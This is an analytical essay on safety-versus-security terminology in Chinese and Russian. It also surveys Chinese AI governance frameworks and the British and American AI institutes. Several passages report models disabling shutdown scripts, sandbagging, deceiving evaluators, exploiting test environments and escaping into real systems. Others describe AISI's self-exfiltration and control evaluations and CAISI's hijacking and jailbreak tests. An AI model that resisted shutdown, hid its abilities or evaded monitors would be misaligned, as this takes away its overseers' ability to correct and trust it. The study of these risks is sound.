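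Russian speakers have another solution, which is to add an adjective to the word for safety. The title of a Russian publication by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses *fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost*, literally "physical nuclear safety", for "nuclear security".

Speakers of these languages can separate the ideas by adding an adjective or borrowing a word. Even when a language has two native words, they may still confuse anyone who moves between industries. These languages are too few to show how unusual English is.

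### The case for *anbao*

Zhao proposed in May 2026 that Chinese computer scientists and engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security, or *anbaoxing* (安保性) when they mean security as a property. *Anbao* already suggests guarding and protection. He prefers it to *anfang* (安防) because Chinese speakers associate *anfang* with burglar alarms, door locks and video surveillance, which would make it an odd name for cryptography or protecting a model's weights. *Anbao* also combines easily with other words, as in *wangluo anbao* (网络安保) for cybersecurity.

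He does not want anyone to rename existing laws or standards. Authors would give the official title first and explain in a note that their own text calls the field *anbao*. They would also put the English word in brackets at first use, and avoid using *anquan* alone in a title, abstract or keyword when they mean security. Newspapers could keep their current wording.

Zhao accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, but he argues that recording it in Chinese takes extra words. An author can explain in a sentence which kind of *anquan* they mean, but a title, a database field or a line on a checklist has no room for that explanation, so people have to work out the meaning from context each time. He supports this with Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's research on classification, which found that the categories an organisation builds into its routines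 affect what its staff notice, ignore and write down.

Zhao's argument relies on a weak form of linguistic relativity, the idea that language influences thought. In this form, people by default think and act in terms of the words they already have. In the strong form, language determines thought, so people could hardly conceive of a difference that their language did not mark. Zhao quotes Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of language mean the limits of the world, but his argument doesn't depend on a claim that strong.

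The weak form is plausible, but Zhao does not measure how much is lost. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of Chinese reviewers the safety case for his self-driving car and counting how many in each group ask for a threat model. One group would read a version that uses *anquan* throughout, and the other a version that uses *anbao* for security.

### Three objections

Zhao considers three objections and thinks the strongest is that established usage cannot be changed. *Anquan* appears in the names of laws, textbooks, university subjects and professional qualifications. He replies that authors can start with new papers, courses and project documents. He also argues that the old usage is a reason to hurry, because every new form or database that uses *anquan* for both accidents and attacks makes the two ideas harder to separate.

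This is a reasonable way to begin, but using two vocabularies also creates problems. For years, someone searching for *wangluo anbao* would miss most of the literature on cybersecurity, which uses *wangluo anquan*. Zhao's proposal is at least easy to abandon, and he expects *anbao* to disappear if it doesn't save people effort.

Another objection is that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term. Zhao answers that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing. He thinks the word's association with public protection is an advantage, because it reminds engineers that security involves people and organisations as well as code.

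Zhao argues that safety and security need separate words even though they are closely connected, just as doctors need separate words for causes, symptoms and treatments. Engineers have to be able to name both to study how a security failure undermines a safety case.

That answer is convincing for accidents and attacks, but less so for misalignment. In Zhao's glossary, AI *anbao* mainly means resistance to threats, misuse and adversarial attacks, while AI *anquan* means the safety of a model or its safe use in a particular system. An agent that disables its own monitor could fall under either term. English-speaking writers already have both words and still disagree about such cases, so Chinese writers who adopted *anbao* would probably disagree about them too.

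### Two industries that already use two words

Zhao's examples of *anbao* in official use come from diplomacy, such as an arrangement between China and Peru to protect Chinese staff and companies. Nuclear power and aviation are a better test of his theory, because international organisations in both fields have separated safety from security in technical Chinese for years.

| Source of the Chinese terms | Safety | Security |
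|---|---|---|
| IAEA glossary, 2007 edition | 核安全 (nuclear *anquan*) | 核保安 (nuclear *baoan*) |
| IAEA glossary, 2018 edition | 核安全 (nuclear *anquan*) | 核安保 (nuclear *anbao*) |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | 安全 (*anquan*) | 安保 (*anbao*) |
| Zhao's proposal for computing | 安全 (*anquan*) | 安保 (*anbao*) |

The 2018 edition of the IAEA's safety glossary, whose Chinese version appeared in 2022, defines nuclear safety as protecting people and the environment from radiation risks. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts. The agency's reports use the same terms, and the bilingual cover of *Nuclear Security* (2022) has *he anbao* (核安保) beneath the English title.

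The IAEA's 2007 glossary made the same distinction, but its translators wrote *baoan*, which has the same two characters in reverse order. Its Chinese index has separate entries for "safety culture" and "security culture", and for the safety and the security of radioactive sources. If the translators had used *anquan* for both safety and security, the two entries in each pair would have had the same name. This supports Zhao's point about indexes, but it doesn't show that nuclear engineers make fewer mistakes because they have a second word.

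Having a second word did not fully separate safety from security either. The IAEA includes malicious acts among the events that nuclear safety deals with, because sabotage can release radiation just as an accident can. It also notes that some measures serve both safety and security. Controlling who enters a nuclear plant, for example, helps prevent both accidental loss and theft of radioactive material.

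Chinese officials do not always use the narrower word for security, even when it is available. The government's 2019 white paper *中国的核安全* ("Nuclear Safety in China") lists the international convention against nuclear terrorism among the agreements it discusses. It also says that China contributes to the IAEA's *he anquan* fund (核安全基金), presumably the agency's Nuclear Security Fund. If so, the government used the broad word for a fund with "security" in its English name, although the narrower Chinese term was well established in the nuclear field.

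The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, also uses *anbao* for security. The Chinese title of its Global Aviation Security Plan (2024) is 全球航空安保计划. One of ICAO's current strategic goals is for every flight to be both *anquan* and *anbao*.

ICAO's Chinese *Aviation Cybersecurity Strategy* (航空网络安保战略, 2019) calls cybersecurity *wangluo anbao*, the same term that Zhao proposed more than six years later. This is a better answer than "firewall" to anyone who thinks *anbao* sounds wrong in computing. The strategy covers attacks on data and communications systems, and asks countries to include cybersecurity in their programmes for both aviation safety and aviation security. It also recommends building a cybersecurity culture on the principles of aviation's existing safety culture. Having two words let ICAO explain how one field should learn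 from the other.

Even so, ICAO's usage was inconsistent in the same month. *执行委员会关于议程项目 12 的报告* (2019), a committee report to its Assembly, uses *anbao* for aviation security but *wangluo anquan* for cybersecurity in a single paragraph. The ordinary Chinese term for cybersecurity was probably hard to displace, as we would expect from Zhao's first objection.

### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" in Chinese and Russian

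On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. The translators had to find three adjectives in each language, including languages with only one everyday word for safety and security. Their choices in the Chinese and Russian versions were different:

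| English | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 安全 (safe or secure) | безопасных (safe or secure) |
| secure | 可靠 (reliable) | защищенных (protected) |
| trustworthy | 值得信赖 (worthy of trust) | надежных (reliable) |

The Russian translation keeps the idea of protection, but the Chinese translation loses it by using *kekao* (可靠), which means "dependable" and does not imply an attacker. The preamble also requires AI systems to be reliable, and the Chinese version uses *kekao* there too, so a Chinese reader cannot tell that one of the English words was "secure". The Russian version uses the same word for "trustworthy" and "reliable".

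The loss is real but limited to the slogan. Where the resolution calls for investment in physical security and the security of AI systems, the Chinese version uses *anquan* and the Russian version uses *bezopasnost*. Readers can work out the meaning from context, although "the *anquan* of AI systems" could still refer to either idea. The translators could have used *anbao*, which other UN bodies had already adopted, but they were not required to.

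The Chinese version also separates accidents from attacks without a special term for security. In the preamble, the General Assembly warns that badly or maliciously designed AI could increase both the risk of accidents (事故) and threats from malicious actors (恶意行为者). The sentence is as clear in Chinese as in English because it describes the two dangers instead of naming two fields.

People whose language has one word can therefore still make the distinction, but they can also leave it out, and are most likely to do so in short labels with no room for a description. A second word such as *anbao* makes the distinction easier to keep, but writers still have to choose to use it.

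## What does *anquan* cover in Chinese AI policy?

Chinese policymakers have mostly kept the single word *anquan* in their AI documents, and they use it for more than accidents and attacks. It can also refer to the stability of the political system, a secure supply of computer chips or, in recent years, keeping AI under human control. Although the country's cybersecurity authorities wrote many of these documents, the documents don't treat every problem as an attack. They do, however, set much more detailed rules for some harms than for others.

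### Censorship and chips in 2019

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote the "AI Security White Paper" that DigiChina translated in 2019. The paper divides AI risks into six kinds: cybersecurity, data, algorithmic, information, societal and national. Societal risks include unemployment and physical injury, neither of which requires an attacker. National risks include threats to the armed forces and to "political system security".

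CAICT also counted the use of AI to provide *anquan* as part of AI *anquan*. This included intrusion detection, financial risk control, and tools that help people censor online content and monitor public opinion. A company that built a better censorship tool would therefore have contributed to AI *anquan*, although few English speakers would call this a contribution to AI safety.

The team hardly discussed misaligned AI. None of the six kinds of risk was about AI systems with aims of their own, and the closest the team came to alignment was recommending, under ethics, that AI be made more consistent with human values. They wanted key technologies to be "secure and controllable", but by this they meant that China should be able to develop its own chips, sensors and basic algorithms, not that people should be able to stop an AI system.

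### Loss of control in the first two frameworks

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, guides the work. None of the three editions is binding.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks in two classes. Thirteen are inherent in the technology, such as biased decisions, poisoned training data and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. The other thirteen arise when people use AI, and range from leaked business secrets to "cognitive warfare". The classes are based on where a risk comes from, so each includes both accidents and attacks.

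TC260 also prescribes some of the same remedies for accidents and attacks. To address bias, hallucination, model theft and adversarial attacks, it tells developers, among other things, to adopt secure development standards, remove as many flaws as possible and make models more robust. This instruction is vague for problems that need such different defences, perhaps because the document is short. It gives only two technical measures for all six risks from models and algorithms.

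Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks and is listed under ethics. TC260 warns that AI may one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans", all without an attacker. In the table at the end that matches risks with remedies, the only technical measure for this risk is to have emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. TC260 recommends the same measure in case AI upsets the traditional social order, for example by changing people's views on having children, though it is unclear how emergency controls would help with that.

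The second edition gave loss of control more space. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes two main changes in its summary, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 added a third class, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of AI on jobs, energy, education and society. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. A more capable system can therefore receive a higher grade even if nobody is likely to attack it.

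The warning about loss of control repeated most of the 2024 list, but TC260 added that AI might make sudden and unexpected "leaps" in intelligence, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles. Jiang cites Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who explained that this meant guarding against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

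*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first and calls for people to keep the final say at critical stages. The paper also reports that TC260 recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

| Measure relevant to loss of control | Edition | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls in key sectors | 1.0 | Restriction |
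| Human authorisation and control when key sectors use AI | 1.0 | Restriction |
| Alignment algorithms for "value and ethical risks" | 1.0 | Alignment |
| Human final say at critical stages | 2.0 | Restriction |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control | 2.0 | Restriction |
| Value alignment, as a principle of trustworthy AI | 2.0 | Alignment |

Four of these six measures limit what a system may do, and the other two concern its aims. None is designed to withstand a model that tries to defeat it, although a circuit breaker is only useful if the system cannot disable it. This is evidence that a cybersecurity committee does not automatically choose measures designed for attackers.

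"Loss of control" is also ambiguous in these documents. In the second edition, TC260 used it for AI that escapes human control and for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might obtain from a model. Escape is usually a misalignment problem, while the spread of weapons knowledge is usually a misuse problem. In the first edition, TC260 used the phrase for breakdowns in cars or medical software after improper use or an outside attack. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature.

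The remedies differ too. TC260 repeated its 2024 recommendation to keep sensitive data out of training, this time to limit the spread of weapons knowledge. Such filtering would do little to stop a model from resisting being switched off.

### Thirty-one risks, with politics first

The authorities were more specific about what chatbots may say. In April 2025 they issued three national standards on generative AI, covering public services, data labelling and training data. The standard for public services, usually known as GB/T 45654, is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. TC260 proposed and manages it, and Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but it supports the registration process for companies offering chatbots in China.

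An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Under the standard's reference method for testing, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. Each risk has a minimum number of questions:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
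| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 |

The company can divide the other 870 questions as it likes. The list starts with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, followed by harm to national security or the national image, and then separatism. The same group also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and harmful false information, most of which other governments also worry about.

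The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group, and should update it every week. It needs a set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and another of at least 500 that it should not refuse. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

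At least 90% of the answers sampled must be free of all 31 risks before the company applies any other filter. This is an average, so like the failure rates discussed earlier, it is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could extract. The drafters address attackers separately by telling companies to monitor inputs for injection attacks and inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. They also include reliability measures, such as making answers more accurate.

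As an alignment measure, companies can fine-tune a model on examples that workers have labelled for safety, covering all 31 risks. One purpose of this fine-tuning in China is to protect the political system, while developers elsewhere use the same technique to make models more honest or less willing to help criminals. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that deceives its developers or resists shutdown.

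This is how AI "safety" comes to include the security of the state. Either of the tests described earlier could classify a politically forbidden answer as a safety problem. In the authorities' view, the system harms its surroundings, which include the state. The harm does not require an attacker, because a sincere question can produce a forbidden answer. The authorities use the word in a recognisable way but have a different idea of what counts as harm.

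CSET's translators chose "safety" for a similar reason. They thought the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. They have translated the titles of related standards inconsistently. They called one draft *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but a sentence they wrote in May 2026 calls the same standard "Security Specifications" and the data-labelling standard "Safety Specifications", although both Chinese titles use the phrase *anquan guifan* (安全规范).

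Chinese publications also vary in how they translate anquan. TC260 uses "Safety" in the English title of its framework but "Safety and Security Risks" in the heading of its closing table. China Daily's Hong Kong site published Jiang's article on the "Safety Governance Framework" with a link to an earlier story that had "security governance framework" in its headline.

CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the standards reflect leaders' concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET questions how closely companies will follow them while racing to release new models. Outsiders may also find compliance hard to judge, because the authorities have often waited months to publish the full text of a new standard.

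### What companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu AI and a subsidiary of ByteDance. According to China Media Project, the companies proposed a system for testing models during development. The English version used "AI safety and security" where the Chinese used *anquan*.

The pledge soon became part of China's diplomacy. On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the government announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan and promised to guide the safe development of AI worldwide. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, held a meeting there the same day. Guests at the meeting included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who have warned about losing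 control of AI.

CAICT and several partners launched an expanded version of the companies' pledge at the meeting, the technology site IT之家 reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The new version adds commitments on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI (the most advanced models). CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. These additions bring the pledge closer to what foreign safety researchers ask for, but testing a model for deception is much harder than publishing a pledge.

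Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article on the second framework, predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace the association as China's main representative on the subject. In July 2026, China hosted the signing of the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, according to the industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The digest also reports that the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments published an action plan on AI cooperation, whose eight actions include working with other countries on *anquan* governance.

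### A third framework, for agents

Within China, AI *anquan* is still usually handled through cybersecurity law and institutions. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and *anquan* supervision. That month, TC260's secretariat published a draft guide to the *anquan* of AI applications in *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), its series of practical guides to cybersecurity standards. The organisations behind the draft include banks and government bodies for health, education and transport.

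CAICT had doubts about how well this arrangement works. Its January 2026 research report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, compared AI *anquan* with traditional cybersecurity and data security. It said that AI risks take more complex and varied forms, that testing is harder, that defences are still at an exploratory stage and that traditional management methods are difficult to adapt. In 2019, CAICT had put most AI risks under "cyberspace security". It evidently saw the limits of cybersecurity methods even though it used the same word for both fields.

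TC260 released its third edition on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The committee wrote it with research institutes, companies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement carried by the state news agency Xinhua. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes of risk but covers agents much more extensively, and has an appendix on managing their risks.

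In 2024, TC260 described runaway AI as a future risk and listed it last. It now lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" as one of four risks inherent in models, alongside hallucination and injection attacks. It warns that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 also says that poor alignment during training can leave a model without a proper grasp of safety rules. This is close to the usual English-language account of misalignment, and it requires no attacker.

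A box in the text gives examples from industry reports:

- After receiving an order to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and went on working.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- To improve their test scores, models exploited weaknesses in a test environment and broke into real systems outside it.

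These examples weaken confidence in the second edition's remedies. A one-click control may fail if the model can edit the program that runs it. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour creates new challenges for controlling models, interrupting them and evaluating their safety.

The framework also lists similar behaviour among the risks of using AI. Under effects on cybersecurity, TC260 describes agents that pursue a legitimate task but form an intention to attack and carry out a cyberattack by themselves. TC260 still classes loss of human control in general as a derivative risk. One agent's break-in could therefore count as a fault in the model, a cybersecurity threat or, in an extreme case, a danger to society. TC260 arranges its technical remedies by the same three classes, so an official who consults only one part might miss useful advice in another.

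For autonomous attacks, TC260 identifies weaknesses in constraints on the model's behaviour, sandboxing and real-time monitoring. Sandboxing is a restriction measure, while the behavioural constraints could include alignment training. Monitoring is adversary-focused only if its designers expect the agent to try to evade it. The committee considers several kinds of defence even where it describes the problem as a cyberattack.

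The preface goes further and raises the question of whether self-improving AI will develop faster than people can foresee or control. It also mentions four "questions of the times". These are probably the four in Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), an article on President Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai that July. One is how humans should coexist with machines that begin to think. Another is how to ensure "security" (the word used in the English version) when algorithms take part in decisions.

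Like its predecessors, the third edition is advisory. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products.

### Is China converging with the West?

Sheehan and Singer see growing attention to catastrophic risk in the 2025 framework. TC260 expanded its treatment of weapons and loss of control and added specific measures. It also worked with leading research laboratories, universities and companies, so the framework gives some indication of what Chinese experts think.

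Sheehan and Singer dispute the claim that China wrote the framework to impress foreigners, although TC260 published an official English translation. They reply that TC260 released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. Within four months, the first edition had also led to a plan for technical standards, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading AI risks.

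In mid-2025, before the second framework appeared, Alex Colville of China Media Project warned against this sort of optimism. He was responding partly to Singer's view that the companies' pledge showed "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on catastrophic risk. Colville found that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the generative AI standards, whose list of risks begins with political content. He concluded that the standards are probably a fair guide to what the companies meant by "AI safety and security".

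He supports this with sample test questions that a key body in the drafting process helped create. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a potential threat to state power, and some academic research or public art as possible terrorism and extremism. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave no programmes and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model suggested some but also recommended government initiatives.

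The test was small, with three models and a few questions, but its results fit the written standard. They are good evidence of political control but weaker evidence of how companies view catastrophic risk, because a company can censor its chatbot and still worry that a future model will deceive its engineers. Colville also notes that two scientists who contributed to the standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. He takes this as a sign that the standards are representative, but it also suggests that the same experts can work on both political control and catastrophic risk.

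The two sides reach different conclusions but agree on some important points. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change. They also think Beijing currently gives more weight to developing AI than to reducing its risks. Much of the disagreement arises because Colville relies on a standard that affects whether a company can launch a chatbot, whereas Sheehan and Singer rely on a voluntary framework.

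In 2025, TC260 was responsible for both a standard that omitted loss of control and a framework that devoted a guiding principle to it. Both used *anquan*, so the word alone cannot explain the difference. The documents' purposes may help explain it. The standard applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so it is unsurprising that it covers political content. The framework covers AI in general and can include more distant dangers.

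The third framework strengthens Sheehan and Singer's case, because TC260 now describes deception and resistance to shutdown as problems that have already occurred. A registration test for such behaviour would be stronger evidence, since companies would have to spend money on it and could fail it. Chinese leaders could introduce such a test without giving up political control since, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control.

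## What changed when the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names?

English-speaking governments, unlike the Chinese government, have to choose between "safety" and "security" when they name an AI body. In February 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies test advanced models and study their risks. Under its new name, the British institute has run a substantial research programme on misaligned AI, while CAISI's published evaluations are mainly about Chinese models. The two bodies' different instructions explain more of this contrast than their names do.

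### What the governments announced

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put national security and crime first. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve someone who means harm. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and the press release did not mention loss of control.

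Kyle nevertheless promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The government was less consistent about whether this focus was new. It said in the press release that protecting national security and preventing crime would "become" founding principles of British AI policy. Ten days later, in a written statement published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), it said they would "continue to be" driving principles.

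In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that same day, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would handle work on bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. He didn't say how much of this work the institute had been doing. He also discussed misalignment, which the press release had left out. Citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He called this a future security risk, so he was using "security" to cover risks that don't involve a human attacker.

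The American announcement came on 3 June 2025 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick put innovation first and said CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in the US government and would arrange voluntary testing agreements with developers. Its national security evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

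CAISI would also study the AI systems of America's adversaries, looking for foreign influence, backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". An American model that hid its behaviour without anyone having tampered with it would not clearly fall under either heading. It might count as a demonstrable risk, since researchers have demonstrated deception in laboratories, but Lutnick's examples don't suggest he meant to include it.

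Unlike the British government, Lutnick did not rule out any subject by name. But he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and gave CAISI the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. His announcement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

### Misaligned AI at a security institute

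The British institute soon returned to loss of control. In March 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described technical work against both misuse and developers losing control of highly intelligent systems. Two months later, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk, at least three of which include harm without an attacker:

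| Area | Does the harm need an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Yes |
| Dual-use science, such as biology that could help make weapons | Mostly, since the concern is misuse |
| Criminal misuse | Yes |
| Autonomous systems | No: a system may take harmful action without meaningful human oversight |
| Societal resilience | No: people may rely too much on AI, or act on unreliable answers |
| Human influence | No: users may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot |

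Bias is not on the list. The institute added societal resilience as a subject for 2025, so it took on some ordinary reliability problems just after it dropped "safety" from its name.

The autonomous systems team uses both safety and security methods. Its researchers adapted fault tree analysis and other techniques from nuclear power and aviation to map the ways people might lose control of AI. They also built a benchmark of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one evaluation, a model has to smuggle out a set of weights while completing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it.

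The team also planned tests for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities or its misbehaviour from evaluators. A model might misbehave only after a date by which testing should be over, or only when nothing suggests it is being evaluated. It might also misbehave so rarely that a small test would miss it.

Another team works on "control", which means limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. In a sample safety case, the team argued that an AI agent inside a company would not leak sensitive information. The argument depends on three claims: that a red team has brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the defences work as well in deployment as in testing, and that developers have predicted the risk cautiously from the results. These are adversary-focused measures, and the team intends to borrow more ideas from security work on human threats.

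The alignment team expects defences of this kind to become unreliable as models improve, so it looks for ways to build systems that don't attempt harm. It began with honesty, because a deceptive system could hide its other faults. One of its methods is the "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a model will have a certain property if its training converges (settles on a stable result). The proof helps little if training stops short of that, perhaps because the model never tried the best available actions, so the researchers also need evidence that training will converge.

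They hope to apply this to debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge questions too complex to check directly. A dishonest debater can quickly construct a tangled argument that an honest debater would need exponentially longer to refute. The institute's researchers were optimistic about solving this problem, though possibly only under strict assumptions.

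This is good evidence that a security label doesn't by itself replace alignment research with defences against enemies. The institute does both, and its alignment researchers explain why they think defences won't be enough. But an agenda written after the renaming can't show whether this work grew or shrank, and it doesn't cover how the institute divides its money.

On its website, the AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants. It gives no separate figures for alignment or control, but its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, is some evidence of commitment. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Amazon, Anthropic and the institute's Canadian counterpart among the partners. According to the institute's *Our priority research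 areas*, applicants can work on preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or on designing systems that do not attempt them.

The British government still uses the word "safety" too. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) described Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, as an adviser on "AI safety and security".

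### What CAISI has published

The American institute already worked on national security before it dropped "safety" from its name. Like CAISI, it belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2024, under President Biden, it set up a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects. CAISI kept the taskforce, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

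CAISI's published evaluations since the renaming include at least six of Chinese models. Five of them covered the following:

| Model evaluated | Date | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Capability compared with other models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Capability compared with American models |
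| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General and cyber capability, hijacking, jailbreaks |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Cyber capability |

NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. At least two of the six evaluations tested both whether attackers could hijack an agent, usually with planted instructions, and whether users could jailbreak the model. At least two measured its ability to help with cyberattacks. Misaligned behaviour does not seem to have been a main subject of any of the six.

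CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek produced its starkest results. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that one DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than American models to be hijacked into following malicious instructions. In jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. By testing for this, CAISI treated political content as a security matter, as Chinese regulators do when they test chatbots for disloyal answers.

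Later evaluations were more favourable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. But NIST (2026) cautioned that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards, however well it does in such tests.

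The emphasis on Chinese models follows from CAISI's instructions. Lutnick had told it to evaluate adversaries' systems, and CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* links the DeepSeek evaluation to a similar order in the government's AI Action Plan. The name change is unlikely to explain this emphasis, since "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" contains neither "safety" nor "security".

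Published evaluations are also only part of CAISI's work. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow CAISI to test models before release. CAISI may look for different things in those tests than it publishes about competitors. Its researchers have also written about models that cheat in evaluations, which can happen without an attacker.

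### The Action Plan and the executive order

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, seven weeks after CAISI got its name. The plan calls for research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. It proposes a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The stated reason is that an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence or in other work where lives are at stake. Interpretability and control are central to research on misalignment, and the government supported them in this plan without using the language of AI safety.

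The plan also covers accidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two NIST staff members, quotes the plan's advice to prepare for AI incidents so that "if systems fail" the effects on critical services will be small. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

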